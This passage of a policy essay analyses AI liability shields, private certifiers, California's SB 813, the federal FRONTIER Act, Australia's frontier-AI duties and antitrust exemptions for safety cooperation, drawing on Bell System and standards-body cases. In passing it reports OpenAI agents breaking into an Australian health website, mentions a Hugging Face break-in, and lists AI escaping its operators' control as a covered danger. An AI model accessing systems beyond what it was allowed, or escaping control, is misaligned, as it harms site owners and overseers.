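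On the same figures, the large developer's victims suffer an average of $100 million of harm a year without the shield. If they always win in court, and lawyers and other costs take half, they recover $50 million. With the shield they recover nothing, so certification has to cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent to leave them no worse off. More generally, certification has to reduce expected harm by at least the share of their losses that victims would have recovered in court. If most claims would fail anyway, that share is small and the shield is easier to justify.

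The small developer's victims would lose little by giving up the right to sue, because its $20 million is 0.4 per cent of their losses. Almost any improvement in safety would make the exchange worthwhile for them, but this developer has no reason to join. A government worried about such companies would do better to require certification or insurance.

### How a shield can weaken care

Suppose the large developer could reduce the chance of a major claim from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent by spending $10 million a year on better monitoring. Without a shield, it would buy the monitoring, because its expected liability would fall by $15 million a year. With a shield, it would save nothing, so unless it feared losing customers, it would buy the monitoring only if the certifier required it. But the developer may be the only one that knows the monitoring would help.

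The staff analysis in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) makes this objection to a bill that offered even wider legal protection. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or exceed the certifier's minimum. The bill also protected companies that used certified products. In the analysis's example, a firm notices serious faults in its self-driving cars but sends them out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the firm or the developer, because the bill made an exception only for intentional misconduct.

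Ball's exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence would probably leave that family with a claim, but they would also bring back some of the litigation he wants to avoid. To decide whether a developer was grossly negligent, a court would have to hear evidence about what the developer should have done, and Ball wants to keep that sort of technical question away from juries.

He replies that liability can also discourage care. A developer that discovers an unlikely but disastrous risk may keep quiet so it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This is plausible if the risk is expensive to fix. Certification would help only if the developer told its certifier about the risk, and it might hesitate if the certifier would then demand the fix. But the developer would lose its legal protection if it hid the risk deceitfully, which gives it some reason to be honest.

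Ball suggests two ways to weaken the shield. The first would limit it to smaller incidents, such as those that cause less than $500 million of damage. The developer in the example would then have no protection against the $5 billion claim and would buy the monitoring. But it would join the scheme only if it expected smaller claims to cost more than $30 million a year. The second is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim produces evidence to the contrary. Ball concedes that some developers might not join for such limited protection.

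### Certifiers that compete for clients

Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier could win business by being lenient, much as the credit rating agencies could with the banks that hired them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis calls this an inherent conflict of interest.

Ball's main safeguard is that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it covers loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. In his example, a certifier secretly lets one client skip an expensive defence against a known attack, and hackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The certifier loses its licence, and the careless client struggles to find a new one, while its innocent competitor easily moves to another certifier.

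That easy move weakens the threat of revocation. Suppose a lenient certifier saves the large developer $15 million a year, and replacing a lost certificate takes six months, during which the developer is exposed to about $50 million of expected liability. The developer would still choose the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation was above 30 per cent a year. A law could strengthen the threat by also removing the shield for harm that occurred under the old certificate.

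Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. If one certifier covered most of the large developers, the commission might not dare to use revocation against it, because that would expose them all to lawsuits on the same day. The commission therefore needs other certifiers with enough spare staff to take over the clients.

He also suggests rules to keep certifiers independent. Certifiers' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, people who had recently worked in the industry could not sit on certifiers' boards, and the law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the certifier would still depend on its clients' fees.

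### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill much like Ball's proposal, though he says he had no part in drafting any legislation. The state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told legislative staff that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers.

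Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, as expected, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, even though the scheme was voluntary for developers. The Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and both it and TechNet complained that industry would have too little say. Their opposition is some evidence that companies valued the legal shield less than Ball assumed, or that they expected the scheme to become compulsory.

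In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A later amendment removed the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, with no liability shield left in it. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This probably changes little, because courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025.

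The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, the private bodies that assess AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The privilege now goes to the assessor, which can advertise that the state recognises its expertise. BSA, a software trade group, had warned that people might come to see a state-designated assessor as necessary even where another kind of check would work better. If large customers come to see it that way, state recognition could become valuable even without a legal shield.

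Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Random Lengths News, it creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. That description does not mention protection for developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. At the upper end, the registry could cost as much as the federal government spends on its AI testing centre.

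### California's next step

On 18 November 2026, four experts whom Newsom had appointed, including Hadfield, recommended replacing this voluntary system with a compulsory one. AI companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, against standards set by the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists three recommendations that concern the assessors:

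- The state would license them, and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise.
- It would consider assigning assessors to developers, instead of letting developers hire their own.
- It would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay them, to help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project.

Assigning assessors to developers would address leniency more directly than Ball's collective penalty, because assessors could not win clients by going easy on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. But assignment would remove the choice of regulator that drives competition in Hadfield and Clark's original scheme. The state would have to set fees and decide which assessor was competent to examine which model, and assessors would have a reason to please the officials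 who gave them work.

The surcharge is harder to defend because developers would pay more tax for more thorough assessments. At an assumed rate of 10 per cent, a developer would pay $2 million in tax on a $20 million assessment, but only $200,000 on a superficial one costing $2 million. The money would also go to computing instead of to the officials who supervise the assessors. A charge based on a developer's revenue would not rise with the thoroughness of the assessment.

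The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that would also make independent verification compulsory. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

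If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a verifier's licence depend partly on results. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety, unless the verifier shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This is a better incentive than Ball's general test of negligence, though it may lead verifiers to recommend every conceivable precaution to protect themselves. An acceptable level of safety is also difficult to measure, because the bill defines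 it as precautions sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree about both the benefits and the risk.

The summary lists no protection from lawsuits for developers. An earlier draft, from June, would have protected the verification organisations, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Such protection makes it easier to find firms willing to do the work, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for doing it badly.

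Developers would gain relief from state regulation. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and verification, or report incidents. It targets existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, which presumably include ordinary negligence law, so victims could still sue. SB 813 might survive because it places no duty on developers, but California's proposed compulsory testing probably would not.

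This benefit is now in doubt. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which state laws would survive if they protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. If the revision stands, developers would have to meet the federal requirements and any stricter state ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. The sponsors may therefore have less need to offer the industry a concession. A bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

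### Australia's condition of entry

Under Australia's plan, developers that meet its safety rules would receive only permission to operate. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company that wants to do business in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government has not yet defined a frontier company, set the penalties or named a starting date.

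The Australian government's plan is ordinary regulation, not an exchange of a duty for a privilege. It avoids the problem that only some developers would volunteer, and it does not take away anyone's right to sue. Its strength depends on how much the Australian market is worth to developers. A developer that earns $200 million a year there (an invented figure) will accept $30 million of extra costs but may leave if they reach $250 million. If it left, some danger would remain, because an AI agent on a server abroad can still break into an Australian website. The government announced the plan on the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into one of its health websites.

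The government may yet add a small legal protection. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting how regulators can use information against a company that volunteered it, and the government has agreed to explore a similar protection for reports of incidents and software flaws. In return, the government would learn about failures that a company might otherwise hide. Victims could still sue if the protection applied only to regulators' use of these reports.

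## Telling a safety requirement from a barrier to competitors

A company that wants the government to keep competitors out can often point to a real danger. For much of the twentieth century, the Bell System (AT&T, its local telephone companies and its manufacturer, Western Electric) ran most of America's telephones. Regulators controlled its prices and largely protected it from competition, and in return it had to provide reliable service that almost everyone could afford.

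Bell's terms of service forbade customers to attach anything that Bell had not supplied. Its engineers had good reason to worry about faulty devices, which could put a dangerous voltage on a line while someone was repairing it, or send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls. But the ban also meant that customers had to rent their telephones from Bell, which bought them from its own factories.

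### A plastic cup and a radio

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Bell told customers that it broke the rules, and in 1948 the manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Seven years later the FCC sided with Bell, because the cup made speech quieter and less clear for the person at the other end.

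A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1956. Nobody had shown that the cup damaged the network, and a caller could muffle the sound just as much by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which Bell allowed. The court held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Bell then permitted such cups but still banned devices that linked other equipment to its lines.

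Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold one of those, the Carterfone, which let someone with a two-way radio, such as a worker in an oil field, talk to someone on a telephone. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, which passed the sound to and from the radio without an electrical connection. Carter sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while Bell warned his customers that they could lose their service. He sued, and the court referred the matter to the FCC. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did no harm and struck down the whole ban. Telephone companies could still propose rules against harmful devices.

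AT&T's next rule let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective box rented from the telephone company. Bell's own telephones did not need one. If the box had cost $2 a month (an invented figure), a customer who kept a $60 answering machine for five years would have paid $120 for the box, twice the price of the machine.

### A published standard

A National Academy of Sciences panel reported to the FCC in 1970 that Bell's engineers were partly right, because uncontrolled equipment could harm the network. The panel thought the protective boxes would prevent this, but so would a published technical standard with a programme to certify equipment that met it.

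The FCC adopted a registration programme for telephone equipment in 1975, and it took effect in 1977 after a court challenge. A manufacturer had its equipment tested and sent the results to the FCC, which registered it. Customers could then plug it into a standard socket without a protective box. A telephone could pass even if it sounded bad to its owner, because the standard covered only four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the telephone company's equipment, billing errors and worse service for other people.

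The network did not suffer the damage Bell had predicted. Even before registration, railways, the armed forces and some other large customers had connected their own equipment without boxes, and AT&T could not show the FCC that this had caused significant harm. Afterwards Americans plugged in millions of telephones, modems and fax machines from other manufacturers. In 2000 the FCC was satisfied enough with the results to hand most of the technical work to an industry body. This record is good evidence that a published standard was sufficient, but weaker evidence that the network needed no standard, because registration presumably kept some dangerous equipment out.

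Bell also argued that its income from equipment kept local telephone charges low, so competition would endanger universal service. An FCC inquiry in 1976 found no good evidence for this. If Bell had been right, the ban would have been a hidden levy on people who wanted a different telephone, and a regulator could have replaced that levy with an open one.

### Who writes the standard

Once a standard is published, firms compete for influence over the committee that writes it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler safety code that most American states had made law by the 1970s. Part of the code covers devices that cut off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel, whose device acted after a short delay, won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller.

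McDonnell & Miller made devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low, and a competitor, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' subcommittee on that part of the boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay was acceptable. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, by six votes to three, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. The Court reasoned that a standards body is best placed to stop people from misusing its name.

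In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Court considered a vote that had followed the standards body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which an expert panel had endorsed. Before the vote, steel-pipe manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest manufacturer, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by four votes, 394 to 390.

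The steel companies had a genuine safety argument, because burning plastic pipe gives off poisonous fumes. But the jury found that packing the meeting was not the least restrictive way to oppose plastic pipe, and the Supreme Court rejected Allied's defence that it had only been lobbying on a future law. Both standards bodies relied on volunteers from industry. The fire association also let almost anyone join and vote, which gives outsiders a voice but lets a company with enough money buy a majority.

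### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions for anyone judging a safety rule that may also shut out competitors:

1. Has anyone shown the harm?
2. Would a narrower rule prevent it?
3. Can outsiders meet the rule at a cost they can bear?
4. Who decides whether they have met it?

Bell's ban on the Hush-A-Phone fails as a safety requirement because the device posed no real danger. The protective box Bell required did address a real danger, but a published standard addressed it too and let other manufacturers into the market. Hydrolevel's device may have met the code, but a competitor's vice-president helped decide whether it did.

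Showing harm is harder for AI than it was for telephones. The FCC could examine thousands of Carterfones that had already been in use for years. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a government cannot wait for victims before it acts. It can still ask for test results that outsiders have replicated, or for evidence of near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer's own warning is weaker evidence, especially if the developer would benefit from the rule it proposes.

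Cost is easier to calculate, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company and a small one:

burden = yearly cost of compliance ÷ yearly revenue

If certification cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, it would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $50 million. The grantor can exempt models that are too weak to be dangerous, or charge fees in proportion to revenue so that large developers pay for most of the testing. Exempting companies because they are small is riskier, since a small company can publish a dangerous model.

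These questions can give conflicting answers. A danger may be real, yet the only effective rule may exclude all but three companies. A government may reasonably adopt that rule, but doing so gives those companies a privilege, so the government should set an end date for the privilege and ask what the companies owe in return.

### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

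AI developers can already cooperate in many ways under these rules. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies designed the exchange properly. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical matters such as an attack's signature or a way to defend against it. Information about prices, costs, output and business plans is more sensitive, because a company that knows its competitors' plans has less reason to compete.

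In the statement, two agencies told companies how they intended to use their discretion. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might already qualify, but the law's wording leaves this unclear. The exemption needs renewing, and ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were among the reasons Congress had not passed a long-term renewal.

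An agreement on when to release models is much riskier legally than an agreement on how to test them. If two developers share a test, each learns about its own model and still decides for itself when to release it. If they agree to wait until March, customers wait longer for a better product, and neither developer has to worry that the other will launch first. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a plain restriction of output, which would be illegal whatever its purpose.

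Good intentions are a weak defence for a rule that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a professional body could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

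Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers delay their next models by three months, and that customers would have saved $200 million a month by using those models. The delay costs customers $600 million. If it reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm and is worth the cost. But a court might give that $1 billion little or no weight. The developers would also keep selling their old models without new competition, so they might agree to a delay even if it prevented no harm.

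Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a kind of checkpoint that falls between a shared test and a shared date. A model that can break into computers on its own would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. Each developer could still proceed as soon as its model passed. Such an agreement is legally safer than a fixed delay, but Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, which look much more like a restriction of output.

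Existing laws only partly protect safety agreements between competitors. A statute on joint research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and companies that notify the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

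### Glasswing's closed door

The dispute over Project Glasswing is about access rather than timing, because Anthropic gives its flaw-finding model only to selected organisations. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter AI Central, describes an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication. According to the analysis, the project could breach the Sherman Act because its members share sensitive technical information and have a tool that their competitors cannot buy. The analysis also claimed that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting their models.

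Anthropic's security reason is that defenders need time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get such a tool. It has better evidence of danger than Bell had, because the UK's AI Security Institute independently confirmed that the model can carry out attacks.

The case for Anthropic's choice of members is weaker, because a small security company outside the programme may be just as trustworthy as one inside it. Anthropic could publish its admission criteria, explain refusals, and open access once similar models are generally available. These steps would reduce the exclusion without giving attackers the model. Anthropic has admitted more organisations since the launch, and some of the others can use OpenAI's Daybreak programme instead, but no outside body can review a refusal.

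Under American law, a company acting alone may generally choose its customers. The complaint therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic and its partners agreed to keep others out. The question is fair because Google and Microsoft are among the partners and also sell AI models, but the evidence described in the newsletter is not enough to answer it.

### Does anyone need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", and he wants any waiver to be narrow and limited to safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. OpenAI says developers do not need an exemption to cooperate on safety.

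Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, distrusts the idea. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington in September. He worries that large developers would first help write rules that small ones cannot afford to follow, and then coordinate without fear of prosecution. He is open to guidance, though. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's decision to withdraw its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in early 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement.

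Three other current and former officials also see no need for new legislation, according to Mondaq:

- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate safety work, and offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating.
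- Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and untested products.

They are probably right about shared warnings and tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the companies from testing unreleased models, but commercial secrecy would explain that equally well. A developer that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it would challenge a specific plan. In September, the department was also considering new guidance on AI safety.

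The officials' answer is less convincing for a joint slowdown. An agency's promise not to sue does not bind state governments or private companies, and a customer who wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times its losses. Kanter is right that each company can make its own product safe, and OpenAI did pause some of its training alone in August. But a company that pauses alone can fall behind one that does not. Just Security published a similar argument for legal protection, that pressure to release better models leaves developers less time for safeguards.

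The compulsory testing that Amodei also wants would slow every developer without a waiver, because each would wait to comply with the law and would not need to make a deal with a competitor. Such a law would not satisfy Ferguson, who objects to combining regulation with exemption, but it would address half of his concern by making the exemption unnecessary. However, Congress may take years to pass it.

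Smaller companies have the most to fear from an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that some of them, along with lawmakers and regulators, have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, is among the critics. A company like Cohere might have to follow a pause or a standard that larger competitors had agreed on in private. But a pause that bound only the leaders would give smaller developers time to catch up, so their interests depend on who negotiates the agreement and whom it covers.

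### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Members of Congress had drafted an exemption months before Amodei's essay. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed adding it to the House version of the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a version in the Senate on 13 July, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026) after *Senate Resolution 801*.

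The amendment covers AI that helps people make biological or cyber weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes its operators' control or improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these. It also covers theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

Two kinds of cooperation would become lawful:

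| | Sharing information and help | Agreeing to delay or limit a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Only to deal with a listed danger | Only to reduce a listed danger |
| **Notice to the Attorney General** | Not required | Required beforehand, naming the danger and the planned restriction |
| **Government approval** | Not required | Not required |
| **Explicit ban on price-fixing, boycotts and dividing markets** | Yes | No |

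Senators Banks and Schiff presented their plan mainly as a defence against espionage. Sen. Jim Banks' press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes shared threat information and coordinated defences. The official purpose of their later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), mentions only "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". But the power to agree on delays matters more than the sharing of risks, because developers can already share most warnings lawfully.

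The amendment would rightly put the burden of proof on the companies that wanted the restriction, which the FCC failed to do in the Hush-A-Phone case. A developer that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Developers that received information would also need internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division before Woodward, acknowledged that sharing between competitors carries risks but thought the exemption dealt with them well.

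Distillation shows why those controls matter. A foreign company that copies an American model may be a security threat, and it is also a cheap competitor. If developers exchange lists of suspicious customers, they could cut off a legitimate business that one of them wants to see fail. The explicit ban on boycotts would help that business if it could find out why it was cut off.

The provision on delays does worse on the four questions. Developers would have to name a danger but not prove it to anyone before they acted. The Attorney General would receive their notice but would not have to approve it. The notice would also be exempt from public disclosure, so a competitor outside the agreement might never learn why three companies had stopped releasing models. A better version would require approval within a few days, publish a summary without sensitive details, and end each delay after, say,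 90 days unless the government renewed it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the stand-alone bill would let courts stop conduct that harms competition or makes AI less secure. That safeguard is useful, but someone has to know about the conduct before they can go to court.

The exemption has not become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the defence bill earlier in the year. Banks and Schiff introduced their version separately on 23 July, with Google among its supporters. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the same day, and FastDemocracy's page on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no action since. Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill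 on 1 December. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add chip export controls to the bill but do not mention the exemption. If the final bill leaves the exemption out, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.
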